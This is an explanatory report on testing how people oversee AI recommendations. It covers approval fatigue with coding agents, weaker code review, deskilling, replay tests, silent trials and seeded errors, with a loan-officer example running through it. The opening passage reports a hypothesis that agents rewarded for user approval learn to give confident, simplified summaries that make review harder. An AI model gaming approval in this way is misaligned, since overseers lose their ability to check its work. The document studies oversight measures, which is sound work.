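*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a version of this loop for AI agents. Developers often use people's approval as a signal of success, but a tired user approves quickly and accepts an explanation because it reads well. If training rewards whatever gets approved, the agent may come to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, even if no developer intends this. Careful review then becomes harder still. This is a position paper that calls the loop "potential", and it doesn't show how often the loop occurs. It does give a reason to compare approvals with an independent measure of quality.

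### Approving what agents do

There is better evidence that people tire of approving. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users for permission before running most commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the figure does not prove that users were careless. The same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, perhaps because plans come up less often and deserve more thought, or because people like to adjust even acceptable plans.

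Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on programming tasks in a test environment. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what for. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, so a test that stopped after ten minutes would have missed most of the decline. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

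The company has a stake in this comparison because it was about to make auto mode the default for many customers. The testers also had no project of their own at risk. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often auto mode blocks safe ones. These limits don't explain the decline within a session, though testers who reached their fiftieth request may have differed from the others.

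Many users had already stopped reviewing every action. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had given standing permission for some commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. An organisation that relies on staff to approve each action should therefore check whether the agent still requests their approval.

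### More code and less review

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. Colleagues normally review each change before it goes into the product. The company reached the goal after ten months, and the total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load doubled.

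| | Earlier share of changes | Latest share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed the change | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

If human review had been catching many serious errors, weaker review should have done visible damage, but He and colleagues found none. The share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results do not fit a simple account in which heavier workload leads to careless review and then to failing software.

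Several explanations remain possible. The AI reviewers may have caught problems that people no longer looked for. Much of the earlier human review may have added little, since about half of all changes were approved without comment both before and after. Or the damage may take longer to appear, because a hidden defect or badly organised code can cause trouble years later without anyone undoing the original change. He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but they cannot rule out harm that their measures miss. Reviewers were also still engaged. AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size, and took about 20% longer from first human review to completion.

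*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, which suggests that a minority of very productive contributors account for it. An organisation that looks only at its average review rate could miss that hardly anyone checks the work of a few contributors.

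### Skills that fade

Fatigue passes after a night's sleep, but a reviewer who has stopped practising may lose the ability to judge cases alone. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting adenomas. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

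This is what loss of skill would look like, but critics pointed out other explanations. Patients were not assigned at random, so those examined without AI after its introduction may have had fewer adenomas to find. The centres also became busier, and hurried doctors may miss more. They performed 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. Even with AI, the later detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the doctors had achieved without it before. That would be surprising if the tool helped and only unaided skill had changed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations, though it may be long enough to get used to waiting for the tool's marks.

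Mitchell and colleagues claim more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's argument about factory operators to people who supervise AI agents. An agent produces plans and actions faster than its user can follow them. The user takes shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests, and gets less practice at the work itself.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise during a long plan. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. The tools do differ in this way, but that doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Much of their evidence on lasting effects comes from users' own reports and early research on related tasks, such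 as a study of brain activity in people writing essays with a language model. Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. They answer that a user needs attention and expertise to use an explanation, and that long use of agents may weaken both.

Proposed measures include breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI. A bank could have each officer decide a few applications a week before the model scores them. This would keep the officers in practice and give the bank a running record of how well each one decides alone.

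## Tests on past cases and in parallel running

A bank can find some faults in the pairing of its officers and its model before any officer sees a recommendation. It can run the model on old applications, ask several officers to judge the same files, or run the model on new applications and hide the output. These tests cost little and put no applicant at risk, because staff still decide every real case as they normally would. But the tests can't show how officers respond to the model's advice, because officers never see it.

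### Replaying past cases

In a replay, the bank runs the model on applications that its staff have already decided. For each one, it needs the staff's decision, the outcome if known, and the applicant's data as they stood on the day of the decision. Data updated since then may include missed payments on that same loan, which would reveal the outcome that the model is meant to predict. The bank should also leave out the applications it used to fit the model.

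It then sets each recommendation beside the staff's decision and sorts the disagreements:

- **By score.** As with the welfare reviewers' overrides, disagreements next to the cut-off point to a different cut-off, and disagreements at every score to other information or inconsistency.
- **By group.** If staff approved far more parents returning from leave than the model would, officers will probably override it for this group.
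- **By outcome.** Where the outcome is known, the bank can count how often each side was right.

The number of disagreements also helps the bank plan for review time. If staff and model differ on 250 of 1,000 applications and an officer needs 15 minutes to settle each one, the reviews will take more than 60 hours. Replaying applications from a recession is a simple stress test of the model, and shows how many of its errors officers would have to catch in similar conditions.

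Replaying past cases can mislead a bank if its officers could see an older model's score when they decided. The bank would then be comparing its new model with officers who had help from the old one.

### Selective labels

Sorting by outcome is harder than it sounds. Suppose a consumer lender replays a new algorithm on 1,000 past applicants. Its staff approved 700 of them, of whom 50 defaulted. The algorithm would also have approved 700, but not the same ones:

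| | Algorithm would approve | Algorithm would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Staff approved | 600, of whom 30 defaulted | 100, of whom 20 defaulted |
| Staff refused | 100, outcome unknown | 200, outcome unknown |

The staff's default rate is 50/700, or 7.1%. The algorithm's depends on the 100 applicants whom staff refused. Its rate would be 30/700, or 4.3%, if all of them had repaid, and 130/700, or 18.6%, if all had defaulted. The staff's rate lies within this range, so we cannot tell from the data who decides better. Staff and algorithm agree on the other 600 approvals, so the algorithm does better only if fewer than 20 of those 100 applicants would have defaulted.

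This number can be estimated from similar applicants if staff had no good reason to refuse the 100. Of the 600 whom both would approve, 5% defaulted. If the 100 look much the same on file, about five of them should default, which gives the algorithm a default rate of 5.0%, better than the staff's. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a single estimate only under two conditions. Applicants with the same recorded data must be equally likely to default whether staff approved or refused them, and staff must have approved some applicants of every recorded type. The first condition fails if, for example, an officer refused someone because his payslip looked forged.

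When staff may have known more than the file contains, the lender can work with a range of possible default rates for refused applicants. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops ways to estimate such bounds. In the example, the algorithm would keep its advantage unless the 100 refused applicants defaulted at four times the rate of similar approved ones (20% instead of 5%). Managers who find a fourfold difference implausible have some reason to prefer the algorithm, but this depends on their own judgement of what staff knew.

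### Using differences between staff

A lender can narrow the range if some officers are more lenient than others. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) reviews several methods, including one called contraction. Suppose a lenient officer approved 900 of her 1,000 applicants, while a strict colleague approved 700 of his 1,000, of whom 50 defaulted. Because the lender knows how all 900 of the lenient officer's loans turned out, it can let the algorithm reject the 200 it rates riskiest and count the defaults among the remaining 700. If there are 35, the algorithm's default rate is 5.0%, compared with the strict officer's 7.1% at the same approval rate.

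This works only if both officers received similar applicants, ideally by random assignment. The officer must also affect repayment only through the decision to lend. If the lenient officer also agrees easier repayment terms, those terms may reduce defaults among her customers. The 700 loans have also passed her review as well as the algorithm's, so if she refused 100 people for good reasons that the algorithm would have missed, the comparison makes the algorithm look better than it is. The lender could instead extend a trend beyond its most lenient officer, as Angelova and colleagues did for bail judges, but this adds an assumption about the trend's shape.

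Comparing officers helps little with people whom nearly all of them refuse. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that standard statistical corrections often fail here too, even if staff used nothing outside the file. A lender that has never approved anyone with a recent bankruptcy, for example, has no such borrowers to give extra weight to. They propose filling part of the gap by treating the unknown outcome as bad for any kind of case that staff consistently refuse.

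That is reasonable if staff agree because they are right, but they may agree because they share a prejudice. A later paper, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), tested a version of the idea in simulations where, as on a child-maltreatment hotline, outcomes are known only for calls that staff chose to investigate. The method gave the best predictions in every scenario except the one where it was expected to fail. An organisation that does not know which scenario it is in cannot count on this result. A lender could find out by approving a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, but this costs money, and a court or child-protection office has much less freedom to try it.

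### Whether staff know something the algorithm does not

Even with complete outcomes, comparing accuracy does not show whether reviewers have anything to add. A doctor may notice facts that an algorithm lacks and still predict worse overall, because she uses the recorded facts badly. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, propose a test for such extra information. It needs past human decisions made without the algorithm's advice, the algorithm's inputs, and the outcomes:

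1. Find pairs of cases with identical, or nearly identical, inputs.
2. Toss a coin for each pair and, on heads, swap the two human decisions.
3. Count the errors that result, then repeat the coin tosses many times, say 1,000.
4. Work out how often the swapped decisions do at least as well as the real ones.

If staff used only the algorithm's inputs, chance would determine which of two cases with identical inputs received which decision, and swapping the two decisions would remove errors as often as it added them. If swapping nearly always adds errors, staff must be using other information to tell the cases apart.

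Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to admit them or send them home. The standard Glasgow-Blatchford risk score uses nine facts, such as blood pressure and haemoglobin, and under guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 are considered safe to send home. Alur and colleagues counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or was readmitted within that time.

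| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Share of patients with a bad outcome who were admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own choice | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The swaps show that the doctors had useful information outside the score. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the decisions increased the number of errors in 42 pairs, reduced it in two and made no difference in the rest. None of the 1,000 rounds of coin tosses matched the accuracy of the doctors' real decisions. The doctors may, for example, have asked whether patients took blood thinners, which the score leaves out. A hospital therefore has reason to hesitate before replacing the doctors with a cut-off of 1 or 2, even though the table alone might suggest doing so.

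The information helped a little, since random swapping would add about 40 errors among the 2,000 patients, or two percentage points. The test does not show that doctors would use their information well after seeing the score. The radiologists described earlier had the patient's history, which the AI lacked, and still combined its predictions badly with their own readings.

Selective labels were a smaller problem here than in lending, because a specialist, rather than the emergency doctor, usually decided on urgent treatment, and the hospitals recorded who came back after being sent home. But Alur and colleagues did not account for decisions that change the outcome. An admitted patient may receive a procedure he would not have had at home, which makes the admission look right. A lender cannot run the test on approvals and refusals because of selective labels, but it could ask officers to record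 a risk estimate for each loan they approve, and swap those estimates.

A null result would not prove that staff have no useful information. With only 100 pairs, the result for the same emergency doctors missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.06), because just six swaps changed the number of errors. A bank whose model uses hundreds of inputs may find hardly any matching pairs. It can pair applicants by their score instead, but a positive result then means that officers add something to this particular model, perhaps only by making better use of the recorded facts. A null result is also weak evidence about rare emergencies, such as the textbook priced at $23 million. Alur and colleagues warn against reading their results as advice to automate, because there can be other reasons to want a person to decide.

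### Noise audits

Replay compares the algorithm with the staff as a group, which assumes that they would all judge a case the same way. In a noise audit, the organisation tests this assumption by having several staff independently judge the same cases and measuring how far they differ. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman defines system noise as unwanted variability in judgements that should be identical, such as sentences for the same crime.

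In Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), Kahneman describes running such an audit at an insurance company. About 50 specialists each set a premium for realistic, routine cases in which financial firms wanted cover against fraud. To measure the noise, he took two specialists at random and divided the difference between their premiums by the average of the two. Premiums of €8,000 and €14,000, for instance, differ by 55%. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the median difference was 55% among the company's underwriters and 43% among staff who settle claims. When the researchers asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much expert judgements vary, the median answer was 10%.

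Noise limits how closely any algorithm can agree with staff. Suppose that on every file, 80% of a bank's officers would decide one way and 20% the other. Two officers chosen at random would agree in 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that always recommended the majority's decision would still be overridden in 20% of cases, and changing the model could not reduce these overrides. To reduce them, the bank would first have to decide which officers' judgement it wants.

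The audit needs no outcomes, so selective labels do not affect it. Ten officers who each review 30 files at 15 minutes per file need 75 hours, compared with 333 hours for the test of joint performance on 1,000 applications. The bank can also see how its officers disagree. If one officer approves 27 files and another approves 18, they probably use different cut-offs. If both approve 20 files but not the same 20, they disagree about which applicants are risky.

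Giving officers a few of the same files again some weeks later shows how consistent each one is. If officers reverse 10% of their decisions without any advice, some of the switching in a before-and-after test would also have happened without a recommendation. An audit cannot show which officer is right, and if they all make the same mistake, it will find no noise.

### Shadow running

In shadow running, the organisation runs the algorithm on live cases, stores each recommendation with the date, and hides it from the people who decide. They work as usual, and the organisation later compares both their decisions and the recommendations with what happened. In medicine this is called a silent trial.

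*The silent trial*, by a Toronto team (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022), describes one that uncovered a serious fault. Some infants have a swollen kidney because urine does not drain properly. Most recover, but some need surgery. The team had built a model to predict from ultrasound images which kidneys would need it. On a random fifth of the original data, the model had an AUROC of 0.90. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a kidney that needed surgery above one that did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

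From August to December 2020, researchers ran the model on 523 new kidney scans while the doctors treated patients without seeing its predictions. The AUROC was 0.50, and at the chosen cut-off the model marked every kidney as needing surgery. The researchers first suspected that the patients had changed, since the new ones were younger and had more obstructed kidneys on the right side. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the original images were processed JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the researchers converted the new images to JPEG, the AUROC rose to 0.85. They retrained the model on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial on 711 scans, where its AUROC was 0.91.

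A replay could not have found this fault, because the old images were all in the old format. If the hospital had skipped the silent trial, doctors would have seen a warning about every child. Hiding the predictions also kept them from influencing the results. The model predicted whether a child would have surgery, and doctors who saw a prediction of surgery might have been more inclined to operate.

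Small groups remain a weakness. In the second trial, the model found all six kidneys that needed surgery among the girls, but with so few cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 54%. Longer trials help, and can also show whether performance changes over time. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports monthly results from a six-month silent trial covering 1,052 admissions at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London.

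Practice varies widely. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 studies published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUROC, but far fewer checked the output against what clinicians found at the time, and the studies included relatively little about how people would interact with the system. No formal guidelines exist, which Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes as concerning.

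Shadow running shows a bank how often its officers and the model are each right alone on the same cases, except where outcomes are missing. These are two of the three results needed to assess joint performance. Shadow running also shows how far their errors overlap, which can't be worked out from the two accuracies. Berger and colleagues use a formula for joint accuracy that multiplies the accuracies, as if the person and the AI made errors independently. If officers are right in 80% of cases and the model in 85%, independent errors would mean that exactly one of them is right in 29% of cases (0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.85). In the bank's example the figure was 25%, because the officers and the model tended to be wrong about the same applications.

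But the bank still would not know what its officers would do in those disputes. If officers keep the answers they share with the model, the pair could get from 700 to 950 of the 1,000 applications right. Shadow running cannot narrow this range, because the officers never see the model's advice. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British trial in which hiding the AI's output from radiologists eliminated the risk of automation bias. That made the trial safe, but it also prevented anyone from measuring how strong the bias would be once radiologists saw the output.

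### Statistical models of reviewers

*SimClinician* (2025) argues for testing designs on simulated clinicians before real ones. Recruiting real clinicians is expensive and requires ethical approval, which is hard to justify without earlier evidence, whereas a simulation can run through many screen designs first. In the paper's testbed, small changes such as an extra confirmation step altered how often the simulated clinicians overrode the AI. The paper attributes this to known tendencies such as confirmation bias. A simulation can show what follows if reviewers have those tendencies, but it can't establish whether a particular hospital's reviewers have them.

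Fitting a statistical model to real people's decisions can make a simulated reviewer more realistic. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) uses a simulator that Vodrahalli and colleagues published in 2022. The simulator takes a person's first answer and the AI's advice, and predicts how likely she is to change her answer and, if she does, by how much. Answers run from −1 (certain and wrong) to 1 (certain and right). If she starts at 0.4, sees wrong advice, and has a predicted 30% chance of moving 0.6 towards it, she ends at −0.2 (wrong) in 30% of such cases and stays at 0.4 (right) in the rest, so her expected accuracy is 70%.

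*Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) fitted such a model to the decisions of people who predicted diabetes with three kinds of AI assistance, and the model predicted those decisions better than the alternatives tested. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) attempted the harder task of predicting the results of arrangements that people had not yet tried. Participants judged whether statements were true while seeing an AI's estimate of the probability. The researchers measured V(*x*), the share of correct answers when the AI's estimate was *x*. They used it to predict accuracy under five arrangements, such as letting the AI decide the clear cases alone, and then tested all five with people. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy.

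The calculation is simple enough for a bank to use. Suppose its model is 90% sure of its answer on 60% of applications, and officers who see the model's estimate are right on 82% of these. On the other 40%, the model is only 60% sure and officers are right 68% of the time. Showing officers every estimate gives an accuracy of 0.6 × 82% + 0.4 × 68%, or 76%. Letting the model decide the applications it is sure about gives 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 68%, or 81%. When the developer updates the model, the bank can redo the calculation with the new share of applications at each level of confidence, without testing its officers again. Agarwal and colleagues, whose experiment used GPT-4o, redid the calculation for the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that people would add almost nothing to what the newer model achieved alone.

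This assumes that an officer responds to "90%" in the same way whatever else changes. She might respond differently if the model now decided all the easy cases itself or if she had just seen it make an embarrassing mistake. The method also needs data from people who have seen the AI's estimates, so it can make later tests cheaper but cannot replace the first one. The participants were members of the public working online, so a bank would have to measure V(*x*) with its own officers.

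### Language models in the reviewer's role

A language model needs no such data, since anyone can instruct it to act as a loan officer and show it recommendations. The evidence from 2026 is discouraging. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, compared language models with 50 people from an earlier study called Rel-A.I. Those people had seen the start of an AI's answer, worded with more or less certainty, and had chosen whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. For questions in college mathematics, the shares who relied on the AI were:

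| Wording of the AI's answer | People | Qwen 7B | Phi 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very certain | 90.1% | 5.2% | 94.8% |
| Moderately certain | 58.5% | 9.2% | 94.8% |
| Uncertain | 14.6% | 0.0% | 83.3% |

One model hardly ever relied on the AI and the other nearly always did. With a different method of questioning, the best of the larger models was still wrong by 22.5 percentage points on average. It also predicted differences between subjects, such as mathematics and law, poorly, with an average error of 8.3 points. Assuming that the subject makes no difference would have given an error of 4.6. Wang and Hu conclude that the models they tested cannot replace measurements of real people. They used open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so stronger ones may do better.

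In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play airline or shop customers dealing with an AI agent. On a scale from 0 to 100 for resemblance to human behaviour, the best model scored 76.0, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably more lifelike. The simulated customers were too cooperative, and when the agent made a mistake they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting. The study tested customers, not reviewers, but the same tendency could make simulated reviewers unrealistic in an important way, since organisations employ reviewers to object to mistakes.

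The choice of language model can also change a simulation's result. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The bank's officers scored two points higher with their model than without it, and three points lower than the model alone, so a simulation with this much variation could easily reverse either finding. Even a correct average would not be enough for a bank that wants to know which officers miss which errors, because simulated averages may resemble human ones even when the variation between people and the patterns in subgroups differ (*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, 2026).

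Simulated reviewers are still useful for rehearsing a test before people take it. Even if they don't behave like loan officers, they can reveal confusing instructions or a log that fails to record first decisions. A bank that wants to use their reliance rates should first compare these with the rates of real officers on the same files. It should also check that the simulated reviewers predict officers' behaviour better than a simple rule, such as assuming that officers accept 60% of the correct recommendations they need and resist 30% of the wrong ones, regardless of the case.

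## Tests that give reviewers good, poor and wrong recommendations

A bank has to show its loan officers some wrong recommendations to find out how they respond to them. Shadow running hides the output from them, and they see too few wrong recommendations in ordinary work. The bank can instead prepare a set of files, decide in advance how good the recommendation on each will be, and have officers work through them. No applicant depends on the answers, so the bank can make the recommendations as bad as it wants.

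Joint Activity Testing is a systematic way to do this. A laboratory at Ohio State University began developing it in 2020. *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, by the laboratory's researchers Morey and Rayo, describes the aim as evaluating how people and a machine perform together as the challenge grows. By October 2021 the laboratory had applied the procedure in four fields, according to Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing*.

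### How the procedure works

The tester first needs a measure of performance, such as the share of correct decisions, and a measure of challenge, such as how hard a file is to judge. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* describes plotting performance against challenge to show whether performance declines gradually or collapses as challenge increases. The Ohio State laboratory calls a tendency to collapse "brittleness".

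For the bank, a test could run as follows:

1. Collect 90 past applications with known right decisions: 30 easy, 30 moderate and 30 hard.
2. Prepare three versions of the model's output for each. The strong version points clearly to the right decision, the middling one sits close to the cut-off and helps little, and the misleading one points to the wrong decision.
3. Have 20 loan officers judge every file once, either without any output or with one of the three versions. A random draw decides which officer sees which version.
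4. Report the results separately for each combination of difficulty and output.

Each of the 12 combinations would then have 150 decisions. At 15 minutes a file, the test would take 450 hours of the officers' time. Suppose these are the shares of correct final decisions:

| Files | No output | Strong | Middling | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 92% | 97% | 93% | 80% |
| Moderate | 80% | 92% | 81% | 52% |
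| Hard | 65% | 86% | 66% | 20% |

If the model's output in daily use is strong in 85% of cases, middling in 10% and misleading in 5%, and the three levels of difficulty are equally common, the officers will decide 88% of applications correctly with the model and 79% without it. A bank that saw only this average would deploy the model without examining it further. The separate results also show brittleness, because the officers' accuracy falls by 27 percentage points from easy to hard files when they work alone and by 60 when the output misleads them.

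The bank can also recalculate the average for other conditions without another test. If a recession made 30% of the output misleading and 60% strong, accuracy would fall to 78%, slightly below what the officers achieve alone. Like the predictions of Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, this estimate holds only if people respond to each recommendation as they did in the test.

### The nurse experiment

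Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods published the largest test of this kind in June 2025. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten patient cases as if monitoring intensive-care patients remotely, and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients who had an emergency and low concern for the others.

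Every display showed the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. It came in four versions:

- no AI assistance;
- a predicted probability that the patient would soon need emergency care, shown as a solid red bar;
- annotations by the AI that highlighted relevant data;
- both the prediction and the annotations.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an article by the three researchers, reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

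Participants can do 120% worse because the percentages compare the change in their concern with how well they told emergency patients from the others without AI, rather than counting wrong decisions. Suppose that without AI they gave emergency patients an average rating of 7 and the others an average of 4, a gap of three points. A misleading prediction that made them 120% worse would shift their concern by 3.6 points in the wrong direction. An emergency patient's rating would fall from 7 to 3.4, below the average for patients who needed no urgent care. At 100%, it would fall to 4, equal to that average.

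The percentages therefore cannot be converted into numbers of patients harmed. The same shift in ratings would also give a larger percentage if participants had barely told the two groups apart at the start. But a result around 100% does mean that the prediction cancelled out what participants could see for themselves. AI Frontiers adds that the algorithm performed poorly on some cases that participants handled easily without it. In principle, participants and the algorithm could have made up for each other's weaknesses, but participants followed the misleading predictions on these cases and confused emergencies with non-emergencies.

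The annotations did little to prevent this. On their own, they had an effect similar to that of the predictions, but weaker. Adding them to a prediction made no significant difference, even though they sometimes pointed participants to data that contradicted it. Rayo's explanation is that the red bar overwhelmed everything else. A different layout might therefore give the annotations more influence, but the experiment did not test one.

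Further analyses suggested that participants were trying hard but could not reliably tell good predictions from bad. Dell'Acqua's recruiters, by contrast, spent less time on each application when the advice was better. An incentive to look more carefully could help a reviewer who has stopped checking, but not one who checks and is persuaded anyway.

A hospital can rely on the experiment's figures only to a limited extent, partly because just 12 participants, less than 3% of the sample, were licensed nurses. The analysis allowed for differences in clinical experience, but 12 people are too few to show how nurses in general respond. AI Frontiers says that neither experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes, but experienced readers in the radiology experiments described earlier were better at resisting wrong advice. A hospital would therefore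 need to test its own staff.

The work was also simulated, as part of a university course. A student who gives a patient a low rating moves on to the next case, whereas a nurse on a ward may pass the same patient again in 20 minutes, hear an alarm or ask a colleague. These chances to catch a mistake could reduce the harm from a misleading prediction, though nurses on a busy night shift might not get them.

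The third limit is the number of patients. The 462 participants each rated the same ten cases, giving about 4,600 ratings. That is plenty to establish how such people respond to these ten patients, but much weaker evidence of how they would respond to others. If two or three of the ten came with a badly misleading prediction, the figures of 96% to 120% apply only to those cases. For a test of an actual product, 100 participants who each judged a different selection from 100 cases would be more informative than 1,000 who all judged the same ten.

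The direction of the result is more certain than its size, because it matches the other experiments in which people saw wrong advice. The direction also supports the two minimum requirements that the researchers draw from the result, according to Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025). People and AI should be evaluated together, and across AI performance ranging from strong to weak.

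### Choosing what to vary

A bank could vary other things besides the quality of the output. To find them, it can work backwards from the outcomes it wants to prevent, which engineers call a hazard analysis. One suitable option is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a four-step method that Nancy Leveson and her colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for systems that people and machines control together.

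The bank first names the losses it wants to avoid and the situations that lead to them, such as refusing a mortgage because of someone else's debts. It then draws a diagram of what each party controls and what information they receive. The officer controls the decision and sees the score and the file. Her manager controls her targets and sees how many files she finishes.

In the third step, the bank takes each action in the diagram and asks how it could become unsafe. STPA distinguishes four ways. For the officer's override, they are:

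- She fails to override a wrong recommendation.
- She overrides a correct one.
- She overrides too late, after the refusal has gone out and the applicant has lost the house.
- She stops too soon. She grants this loan but leaves the faulty credit record in place, so the next recommendation about the same person is wrong too.

An accuracy test would not reveal the last two. Finally, the bank asks why each might happen, and the answers become test conditions:

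| What the tester varies | Example | What a poor result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The model's errors | A stranger's missed payments appear in the score, while the applicant's own bank statements show none | Over-reliance |
| The order of cases | A correct refusal follows soon after an obvious mistake by the model | Under-reliance |
| The recommended cut-off | The same files and probabilities, with a limit of 5%, 10% or 15% | Different goals, if officers keep to a limit of their own |
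| The case mix | Applications from a recession | Habits of reliance that suit only ordinary times |
| Time pressure | 48 seconds a file instead of eight minutes | Working conditions |
| Missing information | The bank statements are absent, but the officer can request them | Over-reliance, if she settles for the score |
| The cost of overriding | A written justification that her manager will read | Working conditions |

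The bank should change one condition at a time to find the cause of a poor result. Suppose officers catch 70% of wrong recommendations under ordinary conditions, 66% when they have to justify each override and 25% when they have 48 seconds per file. The bank then knows that shortening the form for justifying overrides would help little and that it needs more officers or fewer files.

Seven factors with three levels each give 2,187 combinations, which is too many to test. Testing one ordinary condition and two variations of each factor takes only 15, but it can miss factors that do harm mainly in combination. An officer may cope with a missing bank statement when she has time to request it, and with a full queue when the file is complete, but not with a missing statement and a full queue together. The hazard analysis can identify a few dangerous combinations to add to the 15.

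The kind of error in a test also matters. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) had participants rate a simulated AI that highlighted people near railway tracks and sometimes missed someone. The ratings depended most on where people were in relation to the tracks, although participants had been told that the AI could not take this into account. They apparently judged a miss partly by its consequences. Testers probably do the same, and may fill a test with dramatic mistakes that reviewers notice easily. The bank should draw its errors from faults that have actually occurred, including dull ones such as an outdated income figure.

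### Seeded errors

Airports have long checked their X-ray screening of baggage by planting known test cases among ordinary ones, which is also the idea behind seeded errors. Bombs and guns are so rare in luggage that a screener might never see one, so her employer would not know whether she would notice it. Threat image projection therefore inserts a recorded image of a weapon into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that many countries require the system and that airports also use it to identify screeners who miss too many threats. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* adds that screeners who spot the weapon learn at once that it was fictitious, and that those whose monthly results fall below a standard must take further training.

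The inserted images sometimes look unrealistic, which Riz à Porta and colleagues warn could make the system less effective. A screener who spots a gun by the odd edge around it has learned to recognise fake guns. A loan officer might likewise learn that seeded files always contain a certain kind of mistake. The comparison with airports is also imperfect, because a screener searches a picture for an object, whereas the officer has to reject advice.

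The bank can make a good seeded error by taking a past application whose right decision it knows and changing only the recommendation and the reasons shown for it. The file must still contain the evidence that would reveal the error. Other officers should then judge the same files without the recommendation. If most of them also get a file wrong, the file is hard, and missing the error is not a sign of over-reliance.

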